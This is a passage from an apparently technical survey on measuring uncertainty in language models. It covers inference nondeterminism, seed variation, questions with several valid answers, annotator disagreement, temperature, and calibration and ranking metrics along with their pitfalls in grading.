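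Small numerical errors can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In one case, the model gave "know" 49.8% and "have" 43.9% on one setup, but on another "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers can become very different. The effect was stronger in models that write long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32, which keeps much of the memory saving.

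### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same service may give two different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also gave, is that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its parallel processors finish. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that this is not the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit, and generating text normally involves no step that depends on which processor finishes first.

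The main cause is that a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a program that sums rows of four numbers on two processors. If only one row is waiting, the program splits it between the processors and combines the two halves, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows are waiting, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right. With the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each sum rounded to the nearest ten, a quiet server would compute 1010 and a busy one 1000. Real differences are far smaller, but they can still change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

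Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When the GPU programs for the three operations that sum many numbers were rewritten to do this, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new programs are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

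SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. The method still slows servers down. Zhao and colleagues found that the fixed-order programs cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can slow the whole batch by 56%, which may be why the method has been used mainly for debugging. Zhao and colleagues' faster alternative reads each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than the fixed-order programs, but it guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software.

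The repeatable modes can also fail. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by changing the batch size, the way the server splits a prompt, and its reuse of stored results. With the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched to the last bit every time. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, though a mismatch in the last bit doesn't necessarily change the words of the answer. Qin and colleagues' own system, which they formally proved to be repeatable, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

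### Variation between runs and the uncertainty of one model

Developers usually release a model from only one training run, so users can't see how other runs would have answered. Suppose five models trained with the same recipe are asked who won the Battle of Winceby in 1643. Three assign a probability of 0.95 to the Parliamentarians, who did win, and two assign 0.95 to the Royalists. Each model's distribution has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but the average of the five gives the Parliamentarians 0.59 and has an entropy of 0.98 bits. The recipe therefore leaves the answer almost undetermined, even though each model assigns a high probability to one side, and a user of either wrong model sees a confident error. An ensemble can measure this disagreement, but only by running several models.

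By contrast, users can see numerical variation, but it tells them little. The 992 to 8 split over Feynman's birthplace reflects how often the server's traffic led the model to pick one of two close options, not a 99.2% probability for "Queens". Both answers are also correct, because Queens is part of New York City. The variation does show that two tokens were nearly tied at that point, but token probabilities would show this directly.

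### Reporting several runs

Comparing two training recipes requires allowing for variation between runs. In this invented example, a team trains models with each recipe using five seeds and measures accuracy in percent.

| Recipe | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 84 | 79 | 83 | 83 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 86 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 82 | 84.0 | 2.0 |

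A team that trained only with seed 2 would conclude that A is better by two points, but with seed 1 it would find B better by five. Of the 25 ways to pair a run of A with a run of B, A is better in 6 and tied in 1.

The report should give the mean, standard deviation and number of seeds, in this case 82.0 ± 2.0 for A and 84.0 ± 2.0 for B, with five seeds each. The standard deviation describes how far a single run tends to fall from the mean. The standard error of each mean is smaller, 2.0/√5, or about 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the means is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 4.9. B is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so five seeds each are not enough to establish that.

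Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 625 times on MRPC, changing only the random seeds. Their best run scored 91.4, above the published scores of three newer models, XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). Earlier articles had reported 88.0 and 90.7 for BERT. Picking the best of so many runs on only 409 validation examples also rewards luck, so the 91.4 reflects the number of attempts more than the quality of BERT.

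The test questions are a sample too, and the standard deviation over seeds does not account for that. Sellam and colleagues' method, the Multi-Bootstrap, draws both seeds and test examples at random with replacement, recomputes the difference between the recipes, and repeats this many times. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias, one of which seemed to lower the bias correlation by 0.06 more than the other. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, but when they also resampled the 60 occupations in the test set, it rose to 0.13.

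## Uncertainty in the output: several valid answers and random sampling

A single well-trained model can give different answers to the same clear question, even on hardware that produces repeatable results. The answers may be different wordings of the same thing, or different things that are all correct. In both cases the model spreads its probability over several texts, and random sampling determines which one the user sees. Sampling can also select a token that leads to a wrong answer, even when the model gives the right one a high probability. How much each of these effects matters depends on the task.

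| Task | Different wordings | Different valid answers | Chance in decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a sentence | None, because the labels are fixed | Reasonable people choose different labels | None if the program takes the most probable label |
| Labelling each word | None | In "Washington refused", the name may be a person or a place | A random label for one word can clash with its neighbour's |
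| Translation | "He left at dawn", "He set off at daybreak" | The Turkish pronoun "o" can become "he" or "she" | An early word commits the rest of the sentence |
| Open questions | "The Royalists", "the king's supporters" | Either faction, if the request is to name one | One run names the Royalists, the next something false |

Hu and colleagues describe how, in word-by-word labelling, a model also has to decide where each name starts and ends ("King Charles" or just "Charles"), and the labels must be consistent with each other. Translation allows far more variation in wording. If a sentence has five places where either of two words would work equally well, it has 32 (2⁵) good translations. If the model rates them equally likely, each gets a probability of 1/32, even though they all mean the same thing. Training data usually contains only one of them.

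### Why knowing more answers looks like knowing less

Suppose a question has N equally good answers, and a model knows them all and favours none. Each answer then has a probability of 1/N. The surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so every correct answer has a surprise of

−log(1/N) = log N.

Goloburda and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why estimates based on token probabilities mistake a wealth of answers for a gap in knowledge.

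When a model that has learned the four countries of the United Kingdom is asked to name one, and is equally likely to name any of them, each has a probability of 0.25. Its answer therefore has a surprise of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A model that hasn't learned which of the four has Cardiff as its capital may also give each country a probability of 0.25 when asked. The right answer, Wales, then has a surprise of 2 bits, and the entropy is 2 bits in both cases. But confidence in the answer should be 100% for the first question, because all four countries are correct answers, and 25% for the second, because only one is.

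Different wordings of the same answer add to the total uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to name any of four countries, and has two equally likely ways of wording each answer, every text has a probability of 1/8 and a surprise of 3 bits. Grouping answers by meaning removes the one bit that comes from wording but leaves the other two, because England and Wales are different answers.

Real models rarely split their probability evenly among the correct answers. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to England and 0.1 to each of the other three, "England" has a surprise of 0.5 bits and "Wales" has 3.3 bits, although both are correct.

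### Measurements on questions with several answers

Testing this on real models requires questions with complete lists of right answers. Yang, Yoo and Lee collected 2,042 of them for *MAQA*. Of these, 592 are general-knowledge questions from Google searches, which GPT-4-turbo rewrote so that each clearly asked for several answers and the researchers then checked by hand. They added 50 with very long lists of answers, such as the members of the Commonwealth. They wrote 200 of the 400 mathematics questions and adapted the rest from existing tests. Each of the 1,000 commonsense questions combines 5 to 15 true-or-false questions and asks which are true.

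On the general-knowledge questions, the probability of the top correct answer fell as the number of correct answers rose, but the sum of the top five probabilities stayed about the same. So the probability seems to shift to a few other answers rather than spread across many unlikely ones. The evidence is a little indirect, because Yang, Yoo and Lee used only the first token of each answer, which doesn't distinguish answers that start with the same token. The averages come from only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

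In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) varied the number of right answers more systematically. Their 12,000 questions each have one, two, four or six right answers, and mostly differ in details such as the range of years in "Name one person who received this award between these years". They estimated confidence in several ways, including agreement, which is the share of sampled answers that match. If a model recommends ibuprofen for a headache 12 times in 20, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice, acetaminophen gets an agreement of only 0.3, although 18 of the 20 answers are right. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in percent.

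| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence the model states | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement falls even though the questions get easier. If the model split evenly over six answers, agreement would be about 17%. Agreement stayed above that, so the model evidently gives some answers more often than others. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for this model but by only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger models have learned more of the right answers, and they did find that larger models give more answers a probability above 0.1. If so, a model scores lower on this measure when it has learned more right answers.

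In *MAQA*, by contrast, agreement hardly depended on the number of right answers. The two results are compatible because Yang, Yoo and Lee asked for every answer at once, and a complete list is in effect a single right answer. A model that knows both factions in the Civil War can list both every time, but it may alternate between them if it has to name just one.

To address this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers. A model that is guessing tends to spread its probability over so many texts that the sampled ones have a low total. On the full mixture of questions, the sum had an AUROC of 0.767, slightly better than the 0.753 for agreement. The sum also can't detect when a model splits its probability between a right answer and a single wrong one. If a model gives the Royalists and the Parliamentarians 0.5 each when asked who fought for King Charles, the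 sum is 1, but half of its answers are wrong.

### When people disagree about the label

In classification, the "right" label usually comes from a vote among annotators, the people who label the examples. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether a split vote is just noise. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

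If there were one true value and some noise, the ratings would form a single peak. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside, fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks, and checked which fit better predicted the ten. Most pairs had one peak, but about 20% had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra peaks generally helped to predict the unseen ratings. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

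Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used new examples to test whether people disagree only because they imagine different contexts for a bare sentence. Raters disagreed more when they were given more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Paragraphs are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the rise.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 sentence pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. These pairs come from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute" and the second describes the person as "falling to safety". The 100 new annotators split evenly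 between saying that the first sentence implies the second and saying that it leaves the matter open.

The models of the time did not reproduce such splits. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the label distributions from a second group of 100 people were 0.07 away from the first group's on the MNLI pairs, while those of all nine models were more than 0.30 away, slightly further than a uniform guess. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Newer models do somewhat better. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), recent work finds that the label distributions of large language models partly match human disagreement, though how closely varies by model.

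### Telling disagreement from error

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness, and adding more annotators doesn't remove it. Nie and colleagues therefore screened their annotators with easy examples on which more than 95% of people had agreed. Annotators had to get five of these right before starting, and about one example in ten was a hidden check. Anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% could not continue.

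A small panel can also give a misleading result by chance. In the parachute example, three of the original five annotators said "implied" and two said "open". The votes were the same for another example, in which a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones and the question is whether she is listening to music. With 100 annotators, the parachute example split 50–50, but in the headphones example 93 chose "open" and 7 chose "implied".

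Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, measure ambiguity as the chance that a second annotator gives a different label. If pₖ is the share of people who choose label k, this is

1 − Σ pₖ².

The five original labels give 0.48 for both examples, and the 100 new ones give 0.50 for the parachute and 0.13 for the headphones. Klugmann and Kondermann, who also extend the formula to tasks that let annotators answer "can't solve", use Bayesian statistics to calculate how far off the estimate could be. If every split is equally plausible beforehand, a three-to-two vote gives a 95% interval of 22% to 88% for the share of people who would say "implied". For the headphones, only 7% of the new labels were "implied", which is below that interval. Nie and colleagues picked the three-to-two votes out of about 20,000 examples, which makes this less surprising,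 but the two groups of annotators may also have understood the task differently.

A large, careful panel can share a misreading, so a split that recurs may still be a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead examined the reasons people gave for their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same four reviewed the explanations blind and judged whether each was valid, for a total of 7,732 judgments. A label counts as genuine variation if it has a valid explanation and as an error if it doesn't. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but people did better.

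### Training and scoring against distributions

A classifier that learns from majority labels gets the same target, 100% for one label, whether the annotators were unanimous or split 51 to 49. Soft-label training uses their shares as the target instead. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compare the two methods with a standard measure of how far a model's distribution q is from the human distribution p,

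KL = Σ p log(p/q).

If people split 50–50 and the model predicts 90–10, this measure is 0.74 bits. It is zero only when the two match. Soft labels lowered it by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on a politeness dataset and 32% on ambiguous pictures. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change measurably on the other two. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. Singh and colleagues trained only small classifiers on top of fixed networks, so the results may not carry over to models that write text.

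A trainer can also draw one annotator's label at random each time an example comes up. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this method and soft labels optimize the same objective on average, but the random draws add noise to training, and the noise increases with annotator disagreement. Pretraining a language model resembles random drawing because each passage shows only one of its possible continuations.

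Scoring also has to change when people disagree about the right label. Suppose people split 60–40 between two labels on each of 100 examples, and a model matches them exactly by giving the more popular label a probability of 0.6. Scored against the majority label, the model is right on all 100 examples with 60% confidence, so its expected calibration error is 40 percentage points and it counts as severely underconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) credits Joris Baan and colleagues with identifying this problem. A competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) avoids it by scoring systems on how well they predict the distribution of labels or, in a separate task, the label that each annotator chose.

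### What temperature does to the spread

How much the temperature changes the spread of sampled answers depends on how even the initial probabilities are. The table again uses the four countries of the United Kingdom as the example, with each name treated as one token and wrong answers ignored. One model gives each country a probability of 0.25, and the other gives England 0.7 and the rest 0.1 each.

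| Temperature | Even model: each country | Even model: entropy | Uneven model: England | Uneven model: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.94 | 0.41 bits |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.70 | 1.36 bits |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.47 | 1.84 bits |

Both models can name all four countries, but at a low temperature the uneven model names England nearly every time, and an observer would think the question had one answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports something similar for models that imitate survey respondents. At low temperatures, the answers to each of several questions collapsed onto one option. Higher temperatures largely fixed this but produced more invalid answers.

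Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, and at each one the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the right token and 0.02 to a wrong one. At a temperature of 1, it gets all 20 steps right 67% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.125 and the success rate falls to 7%, although the model itself is unchanged. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematical reasoning to wrong tokens at steps like these, where an error spoils the result. They use a small classifier to predict where random sampling is risky and switch to greedy decoding there.

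The effect of temperature on repeated answers also varies with the task. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the consistency of Mistral Large's repeated outputs fell from 0.973 at a temperature of zero to 0.828 at 1.5 in one study, and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. Token probabilities can be unaffected by the temperature setting. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that common software such as vLLM and OpenAI's API typically reports them as if the temperature were 1, whatever setting produced the text.

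The temperature used to measure uncertainty can differ from the one used to answer. A system can show the user a low-temperature answer and draw separate samples at a higher temperature to see how much they vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested models that also take images or sound and found that most sampling-based estimates worked best at a temperature of about 1.

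## How an uncertainty estimate is tested

There is no reference value for how uncertain a model should be about a question, so researchers test an uncertainty estimate by how well it predicts something they can check, nearly always whether the answer is correct. Of the 159 articles that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 used correctness. A few tested estimates against whether the answer agrees with a document in the prompt (11), whether the model's own signals of uncertainty agree with each other (6), or whether the question has an answer as worded (3).

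A test of correctness needs a set of questions, a judge that marks each answer right or wrong, and a metric that compares the marks with the estimates. The choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of estimate.

### Calibration and ranking

An estimate is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Neither implies the other. A website that displays "80% sure" next to an answer needs calibration, but a company whose staff check the least certain tenth of a chatbot's answers needs only a good ranking. Of the 146 articles that tested correctness, 81 reported only how well the estimates ranked answers.

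Suppose a model answers ten questions about the English Civil War. Five answers have a confidence of 0.9 and five have 0.6, and three answers in each group are right. The model is overconfident by 0.3 in the first group, and its confidence matches its accuracy in the second.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps. Sort n answers into groups B₁, …, B_M with similar confidence. Then

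ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a group and confidence(Bₘ) is their average confidence. In the example this is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. A stricter version, the maximum calibration error, reports only the worst group, 0.3.

AUROC measures ranking. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and call their confidences c₊ and c₋. Then

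AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋).

Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (6 + 12/2) / 24, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Because AUROC uses only the order of the scores, it also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as entropy with its sign reversed.

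A risk–coverage curve shows what a system gains by withholding its least certain answers. Sort the answers from most to least confident, and let zᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the system keeps the first k answers, its coverage is k/n and its risk is the share of errors among them:

risk(k) = (1/k) Σ (1 − zᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k.

In the example the risk is 0.4 with all ten answers and still 0.4 with only the five most confident. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) turns the curve into one number by comparing the area under it, A, with the areas for random and ideal rejection:

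PRR = (A_random − A_score) / (A_random − A_ideal).

Ideal rejection would drop the four wrong answers first and bring the risk to zero at a coverage of 0.6. The example's curve is as flat as the random one, so its PRR is 0. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at a rejection rate of 75%, because a system that rejects nearly everything has no practical use.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

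The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared errors of the ten answers add up to 2.85, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.285. The table compares this with three other cases, each with six right answers out of ten.

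| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers (three right), 0.6 for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 for five answers (four right), 0.6 for five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 for the six right answers, 0.2 for the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.310 | 1 | 1 |

A constant score of 0.6 has a perfect ECE but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. No mapping can fix this, because every answer would still get the same score. The scores in the last row, 0.3 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, are far too low as probabilities, but they separate right from wrong completely. A developer could repair them by mapping 0.3 to a number near 1 and 0.2 to a number near 0.

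The Brier score rewards honesty in the following sense. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports c, the expected cost is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The model can't avoid the first term, and the second is zero only when c = p, so overstating or understating its confidence makes the expected score worse. The log score is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is also best on average when c = p, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence gets 0.98 on the Brier score, just under the maximum of 1, but 6.6 bits on the log score, which has no maximum. The ten answers average 1.20 bits, and a constant confidence of 0.6 averages 0.97.

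Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reward a model for separating answers that are likely to be right from answers that are less likely to be. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and the other half have a 0.3 chance. If the model reports the correct probability for each answer, its ECE is zero in the long run. Its ECE is also zero if it reports 0.6 for every answer, because 0.6 is its overall accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, does distinguish the two cases. It is 0.15 in the first and 0.24 in the second.

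### How grouping affects ECE

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all five answers at 0.6 had been right, the model would have been overconfident by 0.3 in one group and underconfident by 0.4 in the other, for an ECE of 0.35. Merging the groups would make these errors mostly cancel. The average confidence would be 0.75 and the accuracy 0.8, for an ECE of 0.05.

Narrow groups avoid this but contain fewer answers, so chance has more influence. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.9 for each answer in one group of five and 0.6 for each answer in the other. Every confidence is then correct, but the ECE still averages about 0.14 because five answers rarely split exactly as expected. An ECE of 0.15 on ten answers is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. With 500 answers in each group, chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 0.014. The adaptive calibration error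 puts an equal number of answers in each group, so that no group is nearly empty.

### Who decides what is correct

All of these metrics rely on the answers being marked correctly. For open questions, many researchers have marked answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from research on summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer. Precision P is the fraction of the answer's words that are in this sequence, recall R is the fraction of the reference's words that are in it, and the F1 score is 2PR / (P + R). Researchers commonly count an answer as right if its F1 score is above 0.3.

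*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples where scoring by word overlap fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended in 1813. The reference was "1813", so the precision is 1/12, the score is 0.15 and the answer counts as wrong. Another model answer was "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the answer counts as right.

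To measure the effect on hallucination detectors, which are uncertainty estimates used to flag false answers, they marked the same answers with both ROUGE-L and a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUROC for Mistral-7B on questions people had typed into Google. Perplexity is based on the average log probability per token, semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings among sampled answers, and EigenScore measures how much the model's internal state varies between samples.

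| Score | Marked by word overlap | Marked by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

When answers were graded by word overlap, assuming that longer answers are wrong beat every detector. The article gives the drop in perplexity's score as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Measured from the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%.

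The inflation did not appear in every case. For the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity and semantic entropy averaged about the same across three datasets whichever way the answers were marked. Putting five example answers in the prompt also narrowed most of the gaps, probably because the models then copied the references' short format.

Janiak and colleagues also had people label 200 answers. The agreement score with these labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The researchers had picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often word overlap fails in ordinary use.

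### Length bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when marking errors matter most. Errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method. For example, if 90% of the "right" marks and 90% of the "wrong" marks are correct, and the mistakes are random, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as

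0.5 + (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) × (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.74.

Errors that depend on the same thing as the score are more harmful, because they can make a useless score look good. In the ten-answer example, the five answers at 0.9 might be short and the five at 0.6 long. This pattern is common when confidence is the probability of the whole answer, since every extra token lowers that probability. A word-overlap judge that rejects all the long answers would then mark three answers right, all at 0.9, and seven wrong, two at 0.9 and five at 0.6. The AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.86, although the answers and their confidences are unchanged.

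Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight estimates with seven marking methods, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the estimates changed with the marking method. Length alone was competitive when marks were based on word overlap or on the similarity of the texts' numerical representations, but it ranked last when language models did the marking. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language models' marks matched theirs most closely.

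Length looks more useful in Janiak and colleagues' results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, it still had an average AUROC of 0.64 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.57 for perplexity. Longer answers were therefore wrong more often in their data, and a detector that relies on length isn't always exploiting a flaw in the marking. But they also showed that the marking is easy to distort. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers to the Google questions up to four times raised the AUROC under word overlap from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

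Language models also have biases as judges. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model helps produce the uncertainty estimate and marks the answers, its mistakes may affect both. They recommend comparing any judge with human labels before using it on a new task. Goloburda and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of 450 answers, depending on the type of question. Their prompt asked for answers of one short sentence, which are easier to mark than long ones.

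### Calibration on long scientific answers

A program can mark multiple-choice questions and calculations without comparing wordings. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test calibration when models reason at length before answering. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Twelve open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, answered 250 questions from each dataset. For multiple choice, the models judged each of the four options separately. They answered each prompt ten times, giving 685,000 answers in total.

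| Estimate | Where the number comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | The share of the ten answers that agree | Best calibrated |
| Stated confidence | The model writes down a probability | Mostly a few high values, with little relation to correctness except in some reasoning models |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its answer being true | Close to 1 for several models, with no meaningful relation to correctness |
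| Claim-conditioned probability | A product over tokens, based on how much probability goes to alternatives with the same meaning | Shrinks towards 0 as answers get longer |

The design made answer frequency easy to compute, because each multiple-choice prompt had only two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". For open questions, a program would have to identify which answers mean the same thing. Judging options separately also raises the baseline accuracy. If one option in four is right, a model that rejected every option would be right on 75% of the prompts.

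In a separate experiment with up to 20 models, Müller and colleagues used the probability of the chosen answer's letter as the confidence and found that ECE could be misleading. They compared two calibration plots, which show the accuracy of each group of answers against its confidence. Accuracy was clearly related to confidence in the first plot and unrelated to it in the second, yet the second had the lower ECE. The second's AUROC was only slightly lower than the first's.

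Many models give nearly all their answers a confidence close to 1, so expected calibration error (ECE) measures little more than the gap between that number and the overall accuracy. A model that always reports 0.98 has an ECE of 0.03 on a test where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.58 on a test where it is right 40% of the time. Its confidence does not help find the errors in either case. This problem becomes more common as models improve, since high accuracy makes constant high confidence look well calibrated. Müller and colleagues recommend publishing the calibration plot and other metrics alongside ECE.

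### Reading a reported number

A result for one task may not carry over to another. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, note that articles on hallucination detectors use different models, prompts and sampling settings, which makes their scores hard to compare. They ran 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets, from trivia to computer code and the use of software tools. Each detector's performance still depended on the task and the model.

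How the judge treats refusals also matters. Janiak and colleagues count them as errors, while Li and colleagues leave them out. In one of Janiak and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B refused 924 of 4,150 questions. Its accuracy was 18% with refusals counted as errors, and would have been about 24% if they had been left out.

How good a score is depends on the base accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. If a model's accuracy is a, a constant confidence of a gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%. A Brier score of 0.05 is therefore excellent at 60% accuracy but no better than a constant confidence at 95%. Each metric also supports only certain conclusions. A high AUROC doesn't justify showing users a percentage, and a low ECE doesn't justify withholding the least certain answers. Neither measures whether an estimate helps the people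 who use it, which some critics consider the more important test.

Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 comes from short factual questions and a model with 7 billion parameters, and it measures only how well perplexity ranks answers. Grading by word overlap marked 7.8% of the answers correct, whereas GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% correct. Many of the apparent errors that perplexity detected were therefore correct answers that word overlap had rejected.

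## Token probabilities and their calibration

The uncertainty estimates that take the least computation need only one answer. A model computes token probabilities as it writes, so a program that can read them can score the answer with almost no extra work. Whether the score matches how often the answers are right depends largely on training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. The later training that turns the model into an assistant often makes them overconfident.

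### Scores from one answer

The sequence probability of an answer with n tokens is the product of the token probabilities, p₁ × … × pₙ. Extra words lower this product even when they add nothing to the claim.

Suppose a model answers the question about King Charles with "Royalists", giving "Royal" a probability of 0.80 and "ists" 0.99. The sequence probability is 0.79. If it instead writes "The side that fought for King Charles I was the Royalists", giving each of the first ten tokens 0.95 and the last two the same probabilities as before, the sequence probability falls to 0.47, although the claim and the model's uncertainty about it are unchanged.

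Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In this example the correction goes too far, because averaging the uncertain token with ten easy ones makes the long answer look more certain than the short one.

| Score | "Royalists" | The full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.79 | 0.47 |
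| Perplexity | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Weighted mean, counting only the name | 0.89 | 0.89 |

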